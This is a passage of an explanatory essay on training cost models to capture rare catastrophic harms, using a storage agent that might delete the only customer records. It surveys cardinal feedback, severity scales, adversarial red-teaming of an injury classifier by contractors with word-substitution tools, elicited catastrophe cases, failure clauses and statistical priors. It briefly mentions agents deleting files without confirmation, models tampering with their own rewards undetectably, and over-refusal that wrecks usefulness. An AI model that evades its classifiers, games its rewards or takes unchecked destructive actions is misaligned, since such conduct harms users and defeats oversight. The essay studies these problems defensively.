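| Severe | 64% | 71% |

The model missed 36% of the severe cases. It probably put most of these at a lower level, since it recognised 94% of all unsafe pairs as unsafe. For a cost model, these errors matter less than the cost assigned to each level. Suppose a developer assigns costs of 1, 100 and 10,000 to minor, moderate and severe harms. If the model wrongly labels 36% of severe cases as moderate, the average cost assigned to severe cases is still about 6,400. If the developer instead uses the level numbers 1, 2 and 3 as costs, a severe harm is assigned only three times the cost of a minor one, even when every label is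 right. However, with the first set of costs, a model that consistently mistook one kind of severe harm for a moderate one would underestimate the cost of that kind by a factor of 100, and the average could hide this error.

The instructions to annotators also affect what the labels can show about rare harms. Annotators were told to consider an answer's later effects but avoid "excessive extrapolation". This is sensible for chatbot answers, since almost any answer could somehow contribute to a disaster. But an annotator who followed the same instructions when judging a storage log would have good reason to ignore an outcome that occurs once in 50,000 jobs.

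### Asking how much an improvement is worth

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that developers need cardinal feedback, meaning judgments of how much better one answer is than another. In its example, the worse answer has an obvious spelling mistake in one comparison and dangerous medical advice in another. Almost every judge will pick the better answer in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry formula treats the two improvements as equally important.

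Preference data can lead a developer to choose the wrong model because it doesn't show how much better one answer is than another. Suppose model A corrects a medical error, an improvement worth 100, while model B gives slightly better answers to two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is better overall by 99.6.

Their theorem generalises the example by showing that no training method that uses only comparisons between answers to the same prompt is guaranteed to pick the developer's favourite model for every possible set of preferences and available models. The proof needs only two models and two prompts, with each model better on a different prompt. Two developers can agree about both comparisons but prefer different models because they disagree about which prompt matters more. They supply identical data, so the method picks the same model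 for both, and one developer gets the model they like less.

The theorem shows that comparisons are insufficient in principle, not that they usually mislead. A developer who already knows that deleted records matter more than untidy summaries can add that knowledge. Comparisons also did fairly well in a small experiment where labellers could say which of two models they preferred overall. A method trained on comparisons selected the preferred model in 83% of 401 cases, compared with 90% for one trained on cardinal feedback.

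To collect such feedback, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The labellers made more than 25,000 of these judgments and reported that each took 6% to 10% longer than a simple comparison. No money changed hands. If $w$ is the stated payment, training minimises

$$\big(r(y') - r(y) - w\big)^2,$$

so the gap between the scores should match the payment, however many judges agree about the order.

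The researchers then trained two chatbots on the same pairs. One used direct preference optimisation, a common method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The other used a version that learns from the payments. The table shows how often each chatbot ranked the labellers' preferred answer higher on new pairs.

| Pairs counted | Comparisons only | Stated payments |
|---|---|---|
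| All pairs, equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All pairs, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

As intended, training on payments shifted accuracy from matters of style to pairs that labellers considered important. But both chatbots were barely better than chance overall, and the gain on the payment-weighted measure ranged from about 4 to 28 percentage points depending on one training setting. The gains were clearest in a simulation where another reward model supplied exact values, and cardinal training achieved a 50% higher average reward.

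Stated payments seem unlikely to reach catastrophic magnitudes. After Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's answers by their standard deviation, most values were close together, and extreme ones were rarer than in the logistic distribution that the Bradley-Terry formula implies. Even in a logistic distribution, only about one value in 75 million is more than ten standard deviations above the mean. In the storage example, the harm from the catastrophe is 200,000 times as large as the saving from one direct deletion.

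The thin tails don't show that people are unable to express such differences, because the labellers were judging ordinary chatbot conversations. The high-payment example that Whitfill and Slocum show is a question about data structures that one chatbot answered with only an error code. Still, the procedure could shrink a catastrophic value if one came up. Suppose a labeller gives 5,000 answers, of which 4,999 are around 1 and one is 1,000,000. That one answer raises the labeller's standard deviation to about 14,000, and dividing by this reduces the answer to about 71. The labeller's ordinary answers shrink by the same factor, but other labellers' answers do not. Compared with theirs, the catastrophe looks 71 times as important as a typical improvement instead of a million times.

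Developers could avoid huge numbers by asking reviewers about the action instead of the outcome. A reviewer who knew the odds should give up as much as 20 units, the expected loss, to avoid a direct deletion, but one who has never thought of the danger would give up nothing.

Choices between lotteries can also reveal magnitudes, and Whitfill and Slocum suggest them as future work. If a judge is indifferent between losing 1,000 units for certain and a one in 1,000 chance of losing the customer records, the records are worth 1,000,000 units. But a judge who followed the distortion that Tung and colleagues used for one simulated user would be indifferent only when the chance was about one in 20 billion. A developer who applied the same calculation to that answer would overestimate the loss by a factor of roughly 20 million.

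### Close calls and hidden differences

Comparisons also fail to show size if judges disagree. Xing calls a comparison hard because close if the two outputs are about equally good, and hard because hidden if they differ greatly but most judges missed the difference. In Xing's attention model, the log-odds of a judge's choice are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference in value, $\beta$ is the judge's attention to it, and $\eta$ is the effect of habit and presentation.

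Suppose 55% of reviewers prefer a log from a job that archived its files to one from a job that deleted them, so that $\ell$ is about 0.2. If habit plays no part, the true difference could be 1 with an attention of 0.2, or 200,000 with an attention of one in a million. Both combinations predict the same choices, so more labels from the same reviewers only make the estimate of the product $\beta\Delta$ more precise. Xing proves that if habit and attention can vary from pair to pair, any set of values can fit the data perfectly. A larger reward model doesn't help, because the labels don't contain the missing information.

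Uneven attention can reverse the learned order. In Xing's example, three items have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Judges favour the best item over each of the other two by about 60% to 40%, but they favour the middle one over the worst by 88% to 12%, because that difference is easier to see. Although the majority is right on every pair, a Bradley-Terry model trained equally on the three pairs ranks the middle item first, because its large margin over the worst item raises its score. If the items were harms and the highest value meant the most severe, a cost model could likewise score destroyed records in an obscurely named folder below a smaller but visible loss.

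Evidence of this problem in real votes is limited. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on pairs of 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. No single set of scores could fully account for the results, but the mismatch was tiny, and pooling votes from different people and prompts might explain it just as well as uneven attention does.

Response times may provide some of the missing information. In an experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

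Xing recommends recording how long people take to judge AI outputs. This should help measure differences that reviewers partly notice. It seems less useful for a missing backup that leaves no trace in the log, because reviewers who cannot see the danger have no reason to decide faster or slower than if a backup existed.

### Scales that combine severity and likelihood

Graded scales give more information than comparisons, but many combine severity and likelihood in one grade. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a scale that OpenAI used to evaluate its models, on which a language model grades how harmful an answer is.

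| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Negligible | The worst case is mild, or harm is extremely unlikely |
| Low | The worst case is moderate, but unlikely |
| Moderate | The worst case is moderate, with more than a trivial likelihood |
| High | The worst case is severe, or moderate or severe harm is likely |

A one-in-50,000 chance of destroying a company's only customer records fits the lowest grade because harm is extremely unlikely, and the highest because the worst case is severe. The grading model is instructed to consider likelihood and severity before choosing a grade, but its instructions don't include the grade definitions or explain how to resolve this conflict.

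If low likelihood decides the grade, a rare catastrophe is graded negligible no matter how large the loss. Direct deletion, with an expected loss of 20 units, would then get a lower grade than a job with a one in five chance of a moderate loss of 50 units, whose expected loss is 10. If the worst case decides the grade, even a one in a trillion chance of the same catastrophe gets the highest grade, and an agent that avoided every such action could hardly do anything. Recording severity and likelihood separately would avoid both problems and let a developer multiply them to get the expected loss.

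OpenAI used the scale to evaluate finished models, while training relied on a different formula. The reward for an answer is

$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. Minor or borderline violations of OpenAI's content policy receive an intermediate safety score, and severe ones receive 0. The reward therefore distinguishes small violations from large ones, but it cannot fall below 0, so a severe violation and one a thousand times worse receive the same reward. A safe answer with no helpfulness at all receives it too.

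Suppose a developer used this formula for the storage agent and scored each job by its result. Direct deletion scores 1 if nothing goes wrong and 0 if it destroys customer records. Archiving is slightly slower and always scores 0.99. With a one in 50,000 chance of disaster, direct deletion averages 0.99998, so the agent deletes, as it would at any chance below 1%. The developer could prevent this by giving a low safety score to every unchecked deletion, including those that end well, but the judge would have to recognise the danger in advance.

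Even so, partial information about severity seems to help with the harms it covers. Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, with o3, which it had trained to refuse dangerous requests. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, but a controlled comparison of two smaller models also showed a shift towards milder failures.

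### Giving more weight to forbidden errors

Rubrics can already express severity through the weights of their criteria, so a natural idea is to raise the weights of criteria that forbid errors. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Eat Your Precision* as a baseline for their own method. They had a language model raise those weights in a set of medical rubrics, then trained a small model on the reweighted rubrics.

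Reweighting made little difference. A judge without a rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 8.5% of the time, compared with 3.1% after training on the unchanged weights. On the HealthBench benchmark, the figure fell from 7.1% to 6.3%. Training on the unchanged weights had also made the model slightly worse at avoiding forbidden errors: the share of these criteria it satisfied fell from 40.4% to 37.2%. Ryu and colleagues did not report this share for the reweighted version, so it is unclear whether heavier weights reduced the errors they targeted.

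Their own method worked much better. It rewards an answer for meeting the rubric and for the share of its sentences that are both correct and necessary. The judge preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and a version that emphasized the rubric slightly more satisfied 42.9% of the criteria that forbid errors. But the method counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps satisfy a criterion in the rubric, so an unprompted warning about a missing backup would lower the score if the rubric's author had not thought of backups.

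In principle, a criterion's weight could express the true size of a catastrophe. The score in these rubrics is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. Suppose a storage rubric has nine ordinary criteria with a weight of 1 each and one that forbids deleting the only copy of the customer records. If that criterion also has a weight of 1, violating it lowers the score by 0.1. A weight of 200,000 would correctly reflect how much more the records matter than speed, but the other nine criteria would then make up less than 0.005% of the score, so the agent would learn almost nothing from them. Each job's score would also still run from 0 to 1, so destroying the records in one job would lower the score no more than failing every criterion in another job whose rubric covers only the tidiness of the summary.

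## Asking for catastrophic cases on purpose

If people rarely mention catastrophes unprompted, developers can ask about them. Elicitation means showing judges cases that ordinary use would rarely or never produce, such as a log in which the storage agent deletes the only copy of the customer records. The cost model can then learn from an example instead of extrapolating. But somebody has to find the right cases, and a training set full of disasters overstates how often they happen.

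### A judge and an adversary

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described this approach under the name "learning with catastrophes". An agent acts in a series of episodes, each producing a transcript of what it observed and did. During training, a judge can read any transcript, including an invented one, and decide whether it is catastrophic. Once deployed, the agent must act without the judge, and a single catastrophe counts as failure.

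A transcript is catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in a situation it could plausibly face. So a judge can object when the agent deletes a folder without checking for another copy, even if the company loses nothing that time.

Developers look for such transcripts by setting an adversary against the agent:

1. The adversary plays the part of the environment, and the agent responds to it.
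2. If the judge finds the transcript catastrophic, developers add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1, reward the adversary, and start again.
3. Once the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row, the agent takes on a real episode.

If an adversary could try every possible situation, a competent agent would eventually stop making catastrophic mistakes. But the number of situations grows exponentially with the length of the transcript, so any real adversary can try only a few of them. Developers then have to hope that the agent won't cause a catastrophe in a real situation that the adversary couldn't produce.

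Every catastrophe gets the same reward of −1. This suits outcomes that developers would not accept at any probability, but like a plain "harmful" label, it doesn't show how severe each one is.

### Questions about imagined behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, turned a similar idea into a working method called ReQueST. It asks a user about behaviour that no agent has carried out:

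1. Developers record an agent moving through its environment, often at random, and train a model to predict what follows each action.
2. A search program uses this model to construct imagined behaviour that would be informative to ask about.
3. The user marks each step of the imagined behaviour as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Developers train several networks to predict the marks, then return to the search until the user is satisfied.
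5. The agent plans its actions with the environment model and the learned rewards.

The search looks for four kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour with | What the user's answer can reveal |
|---|---|
| The most disagreement among the networks | How to score a case the networks are unsure about |
| The highest predicted reward | Bad behaviour that the networks mistake for good |
| The lowest predicted reward | Whether the networks have the right idea of "unsafe" |
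| The least resemblance to earlier questions | How to score a new kind of case |

A search for the lowest predicted reward would probably miss a harm that the networks don't yet score as bad. If they predict high reward for fast deletions, a search for the highest predicted reward is more likely to show the user the dangerous ones.

The search also has to keep the behaviour believable. For an imagined sequence $\tau$, it maximises

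$$J(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how informative the question would be, $p$ is the probability that the environment model gives the sequence, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of realism. This creates a difficulty for rare catastrophes, because an outcome with a chance of one in 50,000 lowers $\ln p$ by about 10.8. A high $\lambda$ therefore steers the search away from the cases developers most need to ask about, while a low one may produce scenes that users can't interpret.

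Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a simple map with a goal in one corner and a trap near the opposite corner. During training, the agent started near the goal and had little reason to go near the trap, but in the test it started on the trap's side. ReQueST's reward model recognised 100% of the unsafe states, even though the agent had never visited them, and the agent never entered the trap. Two methods that used questions only about places the agent had visited recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

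The experiment shows that a reward model can learn about a danger without an accident, but the task was easy. The users were simulated and always answered correctly. Asking about random positions on the map also worked, though it took more questions. Random questions would be much less likely to find a catastrophe that requires an unusual combination of folder, backup and job.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the procedure with real people in a virtual arena where the agent collects apples. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring it, with instructions to stay safe. Feedback on imagined clips took only another 10 hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how good or bad every moment was. The first 500 clips came from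 random actions, and the other 200 from searches for the highest and lowest predicted reward.

Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, whose agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. All of the falls during ReQueST's training were the contractors' mistakes. When the researchers removed every recording that contained an accident and repeated the procedure, the finished agent was about as safe as before. Because it was more cautious, the ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three.

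Rahtz and colleagues point out that the method relies to some extent on near misses. People can mark an approach to the edge as bad before anyone falls, but when a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor, there may be no near miss to mark before the cup drops. For the storage agent, the near misses are the 2% of jobs in which the folder has no other copy. Developers could show reviewers these jobs without having to invent cases.

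### Attacking an injury classifier

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried the adversarial approach on text. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used physical injury in fiction as a stand-in for catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. A classifier rejected any continuation in which a character seemed to be injured, and the language model tried again.

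The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, of which 10% contained a new injury. They then attacked it in three rounds and trained it on what they found. In the first round, contractors wrote 1,492 snippets by hand, looking for injuries that the classifier would overlook. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks, which produced 12,514 more snippets. In the third, contractors wrote 4,904 snippets with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements.

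| Measure | Before the attacks | After training on them |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a missed injury, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a missed injury, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training doubled the effort needed to fool the classifier but did not measurably improve it on ordinary text. The original classifier missed only two injuries in a test of 100,033 snippets, so the test could hardly have shown an improvement. Ziegler told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the results were "a little bit disappointing" because the team had hoped for far higher reliability.

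The contractors also tended to find borderline cases. They had to find an injury that the classifier scored below 5%, which is easy to do with an ambiguous injury. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures. Developers who want severe cases should therefore ask adversaries for severity as well as mistakes.

Rejecting a quarter of harmless snippets did little damage here, because the language model could write another one. People who compared the filtered and unfiltered continuations preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. False alarms would matter more in a system that had to give up on the task after a rejection.

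### Severe cases written by language models

These experiments are early, and the injury classifier had 304 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Developers can now have language models write severe cases in large numbers.

A language model wrote 63.6% of the prompts in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, the dataset whose three severity levels the cost model never used directly. Ji and colleagues wrote safety guidelines and examples for each of 19 categories of harm, gave them to the model with definitions of the severity levels, and asked for three prompts running from minor to severe harm. The model then added context to make the prompts longer and more varied.

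Models trained on the resulting data gave the more harmless answer in 87% to 92% of direct comparisons with models trained on an older safety dataset, BeaverTails. The datasets differ in other ways, including how people and AI labelled them, so the comparison doesn't show how much the spread of severity contributed.

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to agents that use tools. It listed ten categories of harm, such as financial harm, and six kinds of failure, such as acting on a risky or ambiguous instruction. GPT-5.1 combined these with simulated tools to write tasks, each with its own rubric. Of the 2,353 training tasks, 2,000 were harmful, 235 were legitimate but sensitive, and 118 were ordinary. Some criteria in the rubrics are non-negotiable, and an agent that violates one receives a penalty for that whole part of the rubric.

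Training on these tasks lowered the average risk score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 52.7% to 15.9% across four safety benchmarks. GLM-4.7-Flash improved less, from 37.1% to 28.2%. In one test, which resembled the storage example, a user asked the agent to "clear unnecessary files". Most of the models compared deleted files even though the loss could be permanent, while the model trained by Loye and colleagues asked for confirmation.

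That case is encouraging because the request itself was harmless. But the benchmarks measure how agents behave in tasks designed to be risky, so they don't show whether an agent would take a one-in-50,000 risk in a routine job.

### Failure clauses

After a developer has thought of a severe failure, the rubric still has to penalize it heavily enough. Most rubrics add up the scores for each criterion, so points for harmless extras can offset a dangerous omission.

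*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) demonstrates this in medical advice. A model trained on additive rubrics learned to write answers four times as long as before. In one case that called for an ambulance, the advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters. The remedy in the paper, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a medical consultation. If $q_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, group $k$ earns

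$$s_k = \prod_{i \in k} q_i,$$

so failing one criterion loses the credit for the whole group. A language model also adds a failure clause to each group. This names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

The table shows results for a small model, Qwen3-4B. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria that the researchers kept out of training, and coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training.

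| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping accounts for most of the recovery. The failure clauses added 2.3 points, no more than the variation between training runs. Their effect on the reward was clearer. When the researchers added a needless high-risk medical test to the untrained model's answers, the additive reward rose by 0.3 points and ProRubric's reward fell by 5.8.

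The trained model remained well below the untrained one on appropriateness, partly because the group scores are still added together, so high scores in some groups can offset a failure in another. Suppose a storage rubric has three equally weighted groups, for speed, reporting and data safety. A job that destroys the customer records but does everything else well scores two thirds, the same as a safe, well-reported job that was slow. Putting every criterion into a single group would prevent this. But when the researchers tried it, in about two thirds of the batches every answer received the same reward, which gave the model little to learn from.

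The clause should name the unchecked deletion, because one that mentions only destroyed records would apply to only one in 50,000 direct deletions.

### Correcting for too many catastrophes

Deliberately eliciting catastrophes makes them much more common in the training data than in deployment. The extra examples help a model learn what catastrophes look like, but they also make catastrophes seem more frequent than they are.

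Suppose a developer trains a logistic classifier to predict whether a direct deletion will destroy customer records. The model gives each feature $x_j$ of the job a weight $\beta_j$ and computes

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j,$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability and $\beta_0$ is the intercept, which sets the overall level. Let $\bar y$ be the share of catastrophes in the training data and $\tau$ their share in use. If the cases of each kind are otherwise representative, the extra catastrophes leave the feature weights unchanged but raise the intercept by

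$$\ln\left(\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\cdot\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\right).$$

If catastrophes make up 20% of the training cases but occur in only one in 50,000 jobs, the classifier's intercept is too high by $\ln(0.25 \times 49{,}999) \approx 9.4$, which overstates the odds of catastrophe about 12,500-fold. The developer can correct this by subtracting 9.4 from the intercept after training. King and Zeng (2001), who studied events such as wars, describe this method in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*.

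| Probability before correction | Probability after correction | Expected loss after correction | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1.2 million | 0.8 | Delete |
| 20% | 1 in 50,000 | 20 | Archive |
| 99% | 1 in 127 | 7,900 | Archive |

Without the correction, the agent would archive in all three cases. It would delete directly only if the true probability of catastrophe were below about one in 2.5 billion. The storage agent loses at most 5 units per job to this excess caution, but the loss would be larger in a system whose only safe alternative is to refuse.

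King and Zeng warn that, even without oversampling, ordinary logistic regression can make the opposite mistake and sharply underestimate the probability of rare events. Zelig, a statistics package that implements their methods, therefore has separate corrections for small samples and oversampling.

Developers can also correct for oversampling by reweighting the training cases. *Rare Events* gives code that weights catastrophes by $\tau/\bar y$ and other cases by $(1-\tau)/(1-\bar y)$. In this example, the weights are 0.0001 and 1.25. A large network may learn very slowly from catastrophes with such small weights, so adjusting the intercept afterwards seems better here.

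Both corrections require an estimate of $\tau$, and Zelig accepts a range when the exact value is unknown. The range may be too wide to show whether the agent should archive or delete. If the true rate lies between one in 10,000 and one in 250,000, the expected loss from an average deletion is 100 units at the higher rate, where the agent should archive, and 4 units at the lower rate, where it should delete.

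The elicited catastrophes must also resemble real ones. If they all involve folders named "customer records", but the real danger is in folders with ordinary names, the classifier will learn the wrong feature weights, and lowering the intercept cannot correct them.

Whether a cost model needs the correction depends on what it predicts. A model that estimates how bad a described outcome is does not need it, because losing the customer records is equally bad however often it happens. More examples simply make the estimate more accurate. The correction could even be harmful in a model like the one in *Safe RLHF*, where a score above zero means harmful. Subtracting 9.4 would turn a score of 6.9 for destroying the records into −2.5, which would mark their destruction as safe.

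A model does need the correction if it predicts the chance of a catastrophe from the agent's plan, or if it combines probability and severity in a single score. ReQueST's reward model combines them by multiplying the probabilities of "good", "neutral" and "unsafe" by fixed rewards. This caused no problem in the map experiment, because the agent's position determined whether it was in the trap. But if the same plan can end well or badly, extra examples of the bad ending will inflate the predicted probability of a catastrophe.

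The correction is also unnecessary when developers use a score only to rank cases and they set the cut-off using realistic data. Ziegler and colleagues repeated snippets with injuries up to five times in training, but they chose the cut-off by testing how strict the filter could be before the stories got worse. The correction would have lowered every score and the cut-off by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so the filter would have made the same decisions.

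The simplest arrangement is probably to use elicited cases to learn severity, estimate probability from ordinary jobs, and multiply the two.

### Harms that nobody imagines or recognises

Asking for catastrophic cases can only turn up harms that a person or model comes up with. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their 19 categories may not cover every harm, and none covers accidental data loss. Loye and colleagues sometimes left the category blank so that GPT-5.1 could propose a harm, but they still warn that their agents may fail in new situations outside their list. GPT-5.1 also wrote both the tasks and the rubrics, so both could omit the same danger. Failure clauses, like other criteria that penalise only anticipated errors, have the same weakness.

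A well-chosen case helps only if the judge can see what is wrong with it. Rahtz and colleagues assume that people can recognise unsafe states, but doubt this will always hold, because future systems may find ways to tamper with their own rewards that people can't detect. Christiano proposed giving the job of judging to a team of people and AI systems more capable than the agent in training. In more ordinary cases, giving the judge more information may be enough. For example, a reviewer who can't tell from a log whether another copy exists could look at the backup records or, as with hindsight feedback, at what happened later.

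A direct question can also make a reviewer's silence more informative. Suppose that asking "could this folder hold the only copy?" makes reviewers warn about 90% of dangerous jobs instead of 5%, but also about 30% of safe ones. If 2% of jobs are dangerous, about 94% of the warnings are false. The question is still useful because a job that draws no warning has only a 0.3% chance of being dangerous, which is low enough to justify direct deletion. An agent that archives after every warning and deletes otherwise loses about 3.6 units per job on average, compared with 5 if it always archives and 20 if it always deletes.

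False alarms become a bigger problem if a system learns to treat anything that resembles a disaster as forbidden. Vivid descriptions may encourage this, because people tend to overweight small probabilities that they read about. Asking judges how bad an outcome would be is therefore safer than asking them whether the agent should take the risk.

Loye and colleagues included ordinary tasks to limit unnecessary refusals, but Qwen3-8B's score on a general test of tool use still fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. A low risk score also doesn't guarantee that a model is still useful. When the team used another method to train the larger Qwen3-14B on fixed pairs of good and bad responses, its average risk fell to 11.8%, but its tool-use score fell from 85.3% to 0.2%.

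Developers could pair each elicited catastrophe with a harmless case that differs in one detail, such as the same deletion from a folder with a verified backup. Training on these pairs could help the cost model learn to respond to the missing backup rather than to the word "delete".

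## Prior assumptions about how bad unmentioned outcomes could be

Asking for catastrophic cases works only for harms that somebody thinks of. For any other harm, the developer still has to choose what the cost model assumes, even if that is a cost of zero. The developer can state a prior, which is an assumption about how likely or how severe the unmentioned outcome could be, and revise it as data come in. Statisticians have worked out much of how to do this for likelihood. Severity is harder because jobs that went well provide no evidence about how large a loss would be.

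### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a team reviews $n$ direct deletions and finds no catastrophe. If each job has the same chance $p$ of ending in one, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

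*Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* illustrates the rule of three with a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages and can conclude only that fewer than about 15% of pages have one. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that nobody had died in their series of keyhole operations.

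After 10,000 clean storage jobs, the bound is three in 10,000. With a loss of 1,000,000 units, that still allows an expected loss of 300 units per job, 60 times what direct deletion saves. It would take about 600,000 clean jobs to lower the allowed expected loss to the 5 units per job that direct deletion saves.

Researchers can easily mistake an absence of failures for a finding about behaviour. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model's tools failed at random. The three lowest failure rates ranged from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Each rate was tested in 30 runs of 50 trials, and none of the 90 runs contained a failure. About 88 of them would be expected to have no failures by chance alone, so the result reflected the number of trials rather than a change in the model.

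A clean record is much better evidence about common harms than about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a safety test of 520 prompts on which a model never misbehaves. This result is about 14 times as likely if the model misbehaves on 0.5% of prompts as if it does so on 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%. In the storage example, the agent should delete if the chance of catastrophe is one in a million and archive if it is one in 50,000. A record of 10,000 clean jobs is only 1.2 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. A developer who started with even odds between the two rates would still give the higher one a 45% probability after seeing that record.

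### How the prior decides

With so little information in the data, the prior largely determines the estimate. A common choice for an unknown chance is the beta distribution, which works like an imaginary record of $a$ catastrophes in $N$ earlier jobs. After $n$ real jobs without a catastrophe, the estimated chance for the next job is

$$\frac{a}{N+n}.$$

The table shows what different priors imply after 10,000 clean jobs.

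| Prior | Imaginary record | Estimated chance | Expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 in 0 | 0 | 0 | Delete |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 in 1 | 1 in 20,000 | 50 | Archive |
| Uniform | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Archive |
| Correct average, strong | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 60,000 | 17 | Archive |
| Correct average, weak | 0.02 in 1,000 | 1 in 550,000 | 2 | Delete |
| Optimistic | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,010,000 | 1 | Delete |

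Statisticians call the empty, Jeffreys and uniform priors non-informative because these priors are meant to let the data determine the answer. But Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that the three priors give very different answers when the event has never occurred. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) found in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that only two of the common non-informative priors, the uniform prior and one named after Zellner, agree with the rule of three.

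The uniform prior leads to the right choice here, but for a poor reason. It treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which implies a 50% chance that the first job destroys the records, and nobody believes the risk is that high. With this prior, the agent would need almost 200,000 clean jobs before it deleted anything directly, even if deletion were perfectly safe.

The optimistic prior leads to the wrong choice. It puts the expected loss at about 1 unit, when the true figure is 20, because the million imaginary jobs it assumes outweigh the 10,000 real ones. It assigns a probability of about two in a billion to a rate of one in 50,000 or higher. Only a real record of about a million comparable jobs could justify this prior.

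A prior can have the correct average and still lead the agent to delete. If the average of one in 50,000 has the weight of 50,000 observed jobs, the clean record lowers the expected loss only from 20 units to 17. If it has the weight of 1,000 jobs, the expected loss falls to 2. This is because a weak beta prior with such a low average puts most of its probability very close to zero and a little on much higher rates, which the clean record then makes unlikely. The agent archives only if the prior has the weight of at least 3,333 jobs.

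Developers can avoid inventing details they cannot justify. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) presents a method for safety-critical software in which an assessor states only the parts of the prior that have good evidence behind them, then uses the worst result that any prior with those parts could give.

The optimistic prior, for example, gives a 63% probability that the chance of catastrophe is one in a million or less. Suppose the developer accepts that figure but assumes nothing about how the other 37% is distributed. After 10,000 jobs without a catastrophe, the worst case is that all of the 37% lies at a rate of about one in 8,400, since a much higher rate would probably have produced a catastrophe by now. The expected loss is then 19 units instead of 1, so the agent archives. The developer would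 have to be about 90% sure that the chance is one in a million or less for the agent to delete directly in the worst case. Like the rule of three, this calculation assumes independent jobs, and Salako and Muhammad warn that small departures from independence can change the results a lot.

### Candid or conservative

Winkler and colleagues argue for being "candid" rather than "conservative". They want analysts to put everything they know into the prior and use the whole range of probabilities that results, instead of a single cautious bound.

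Winkler and colleagues' main example is a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on scans. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients to receive the new one had such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's rate, twelve times the old rate. Winkler and colleagues instead start from the old rate of 0.15% and assume a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%. Their estimate after the 167 patients is 0.022%.

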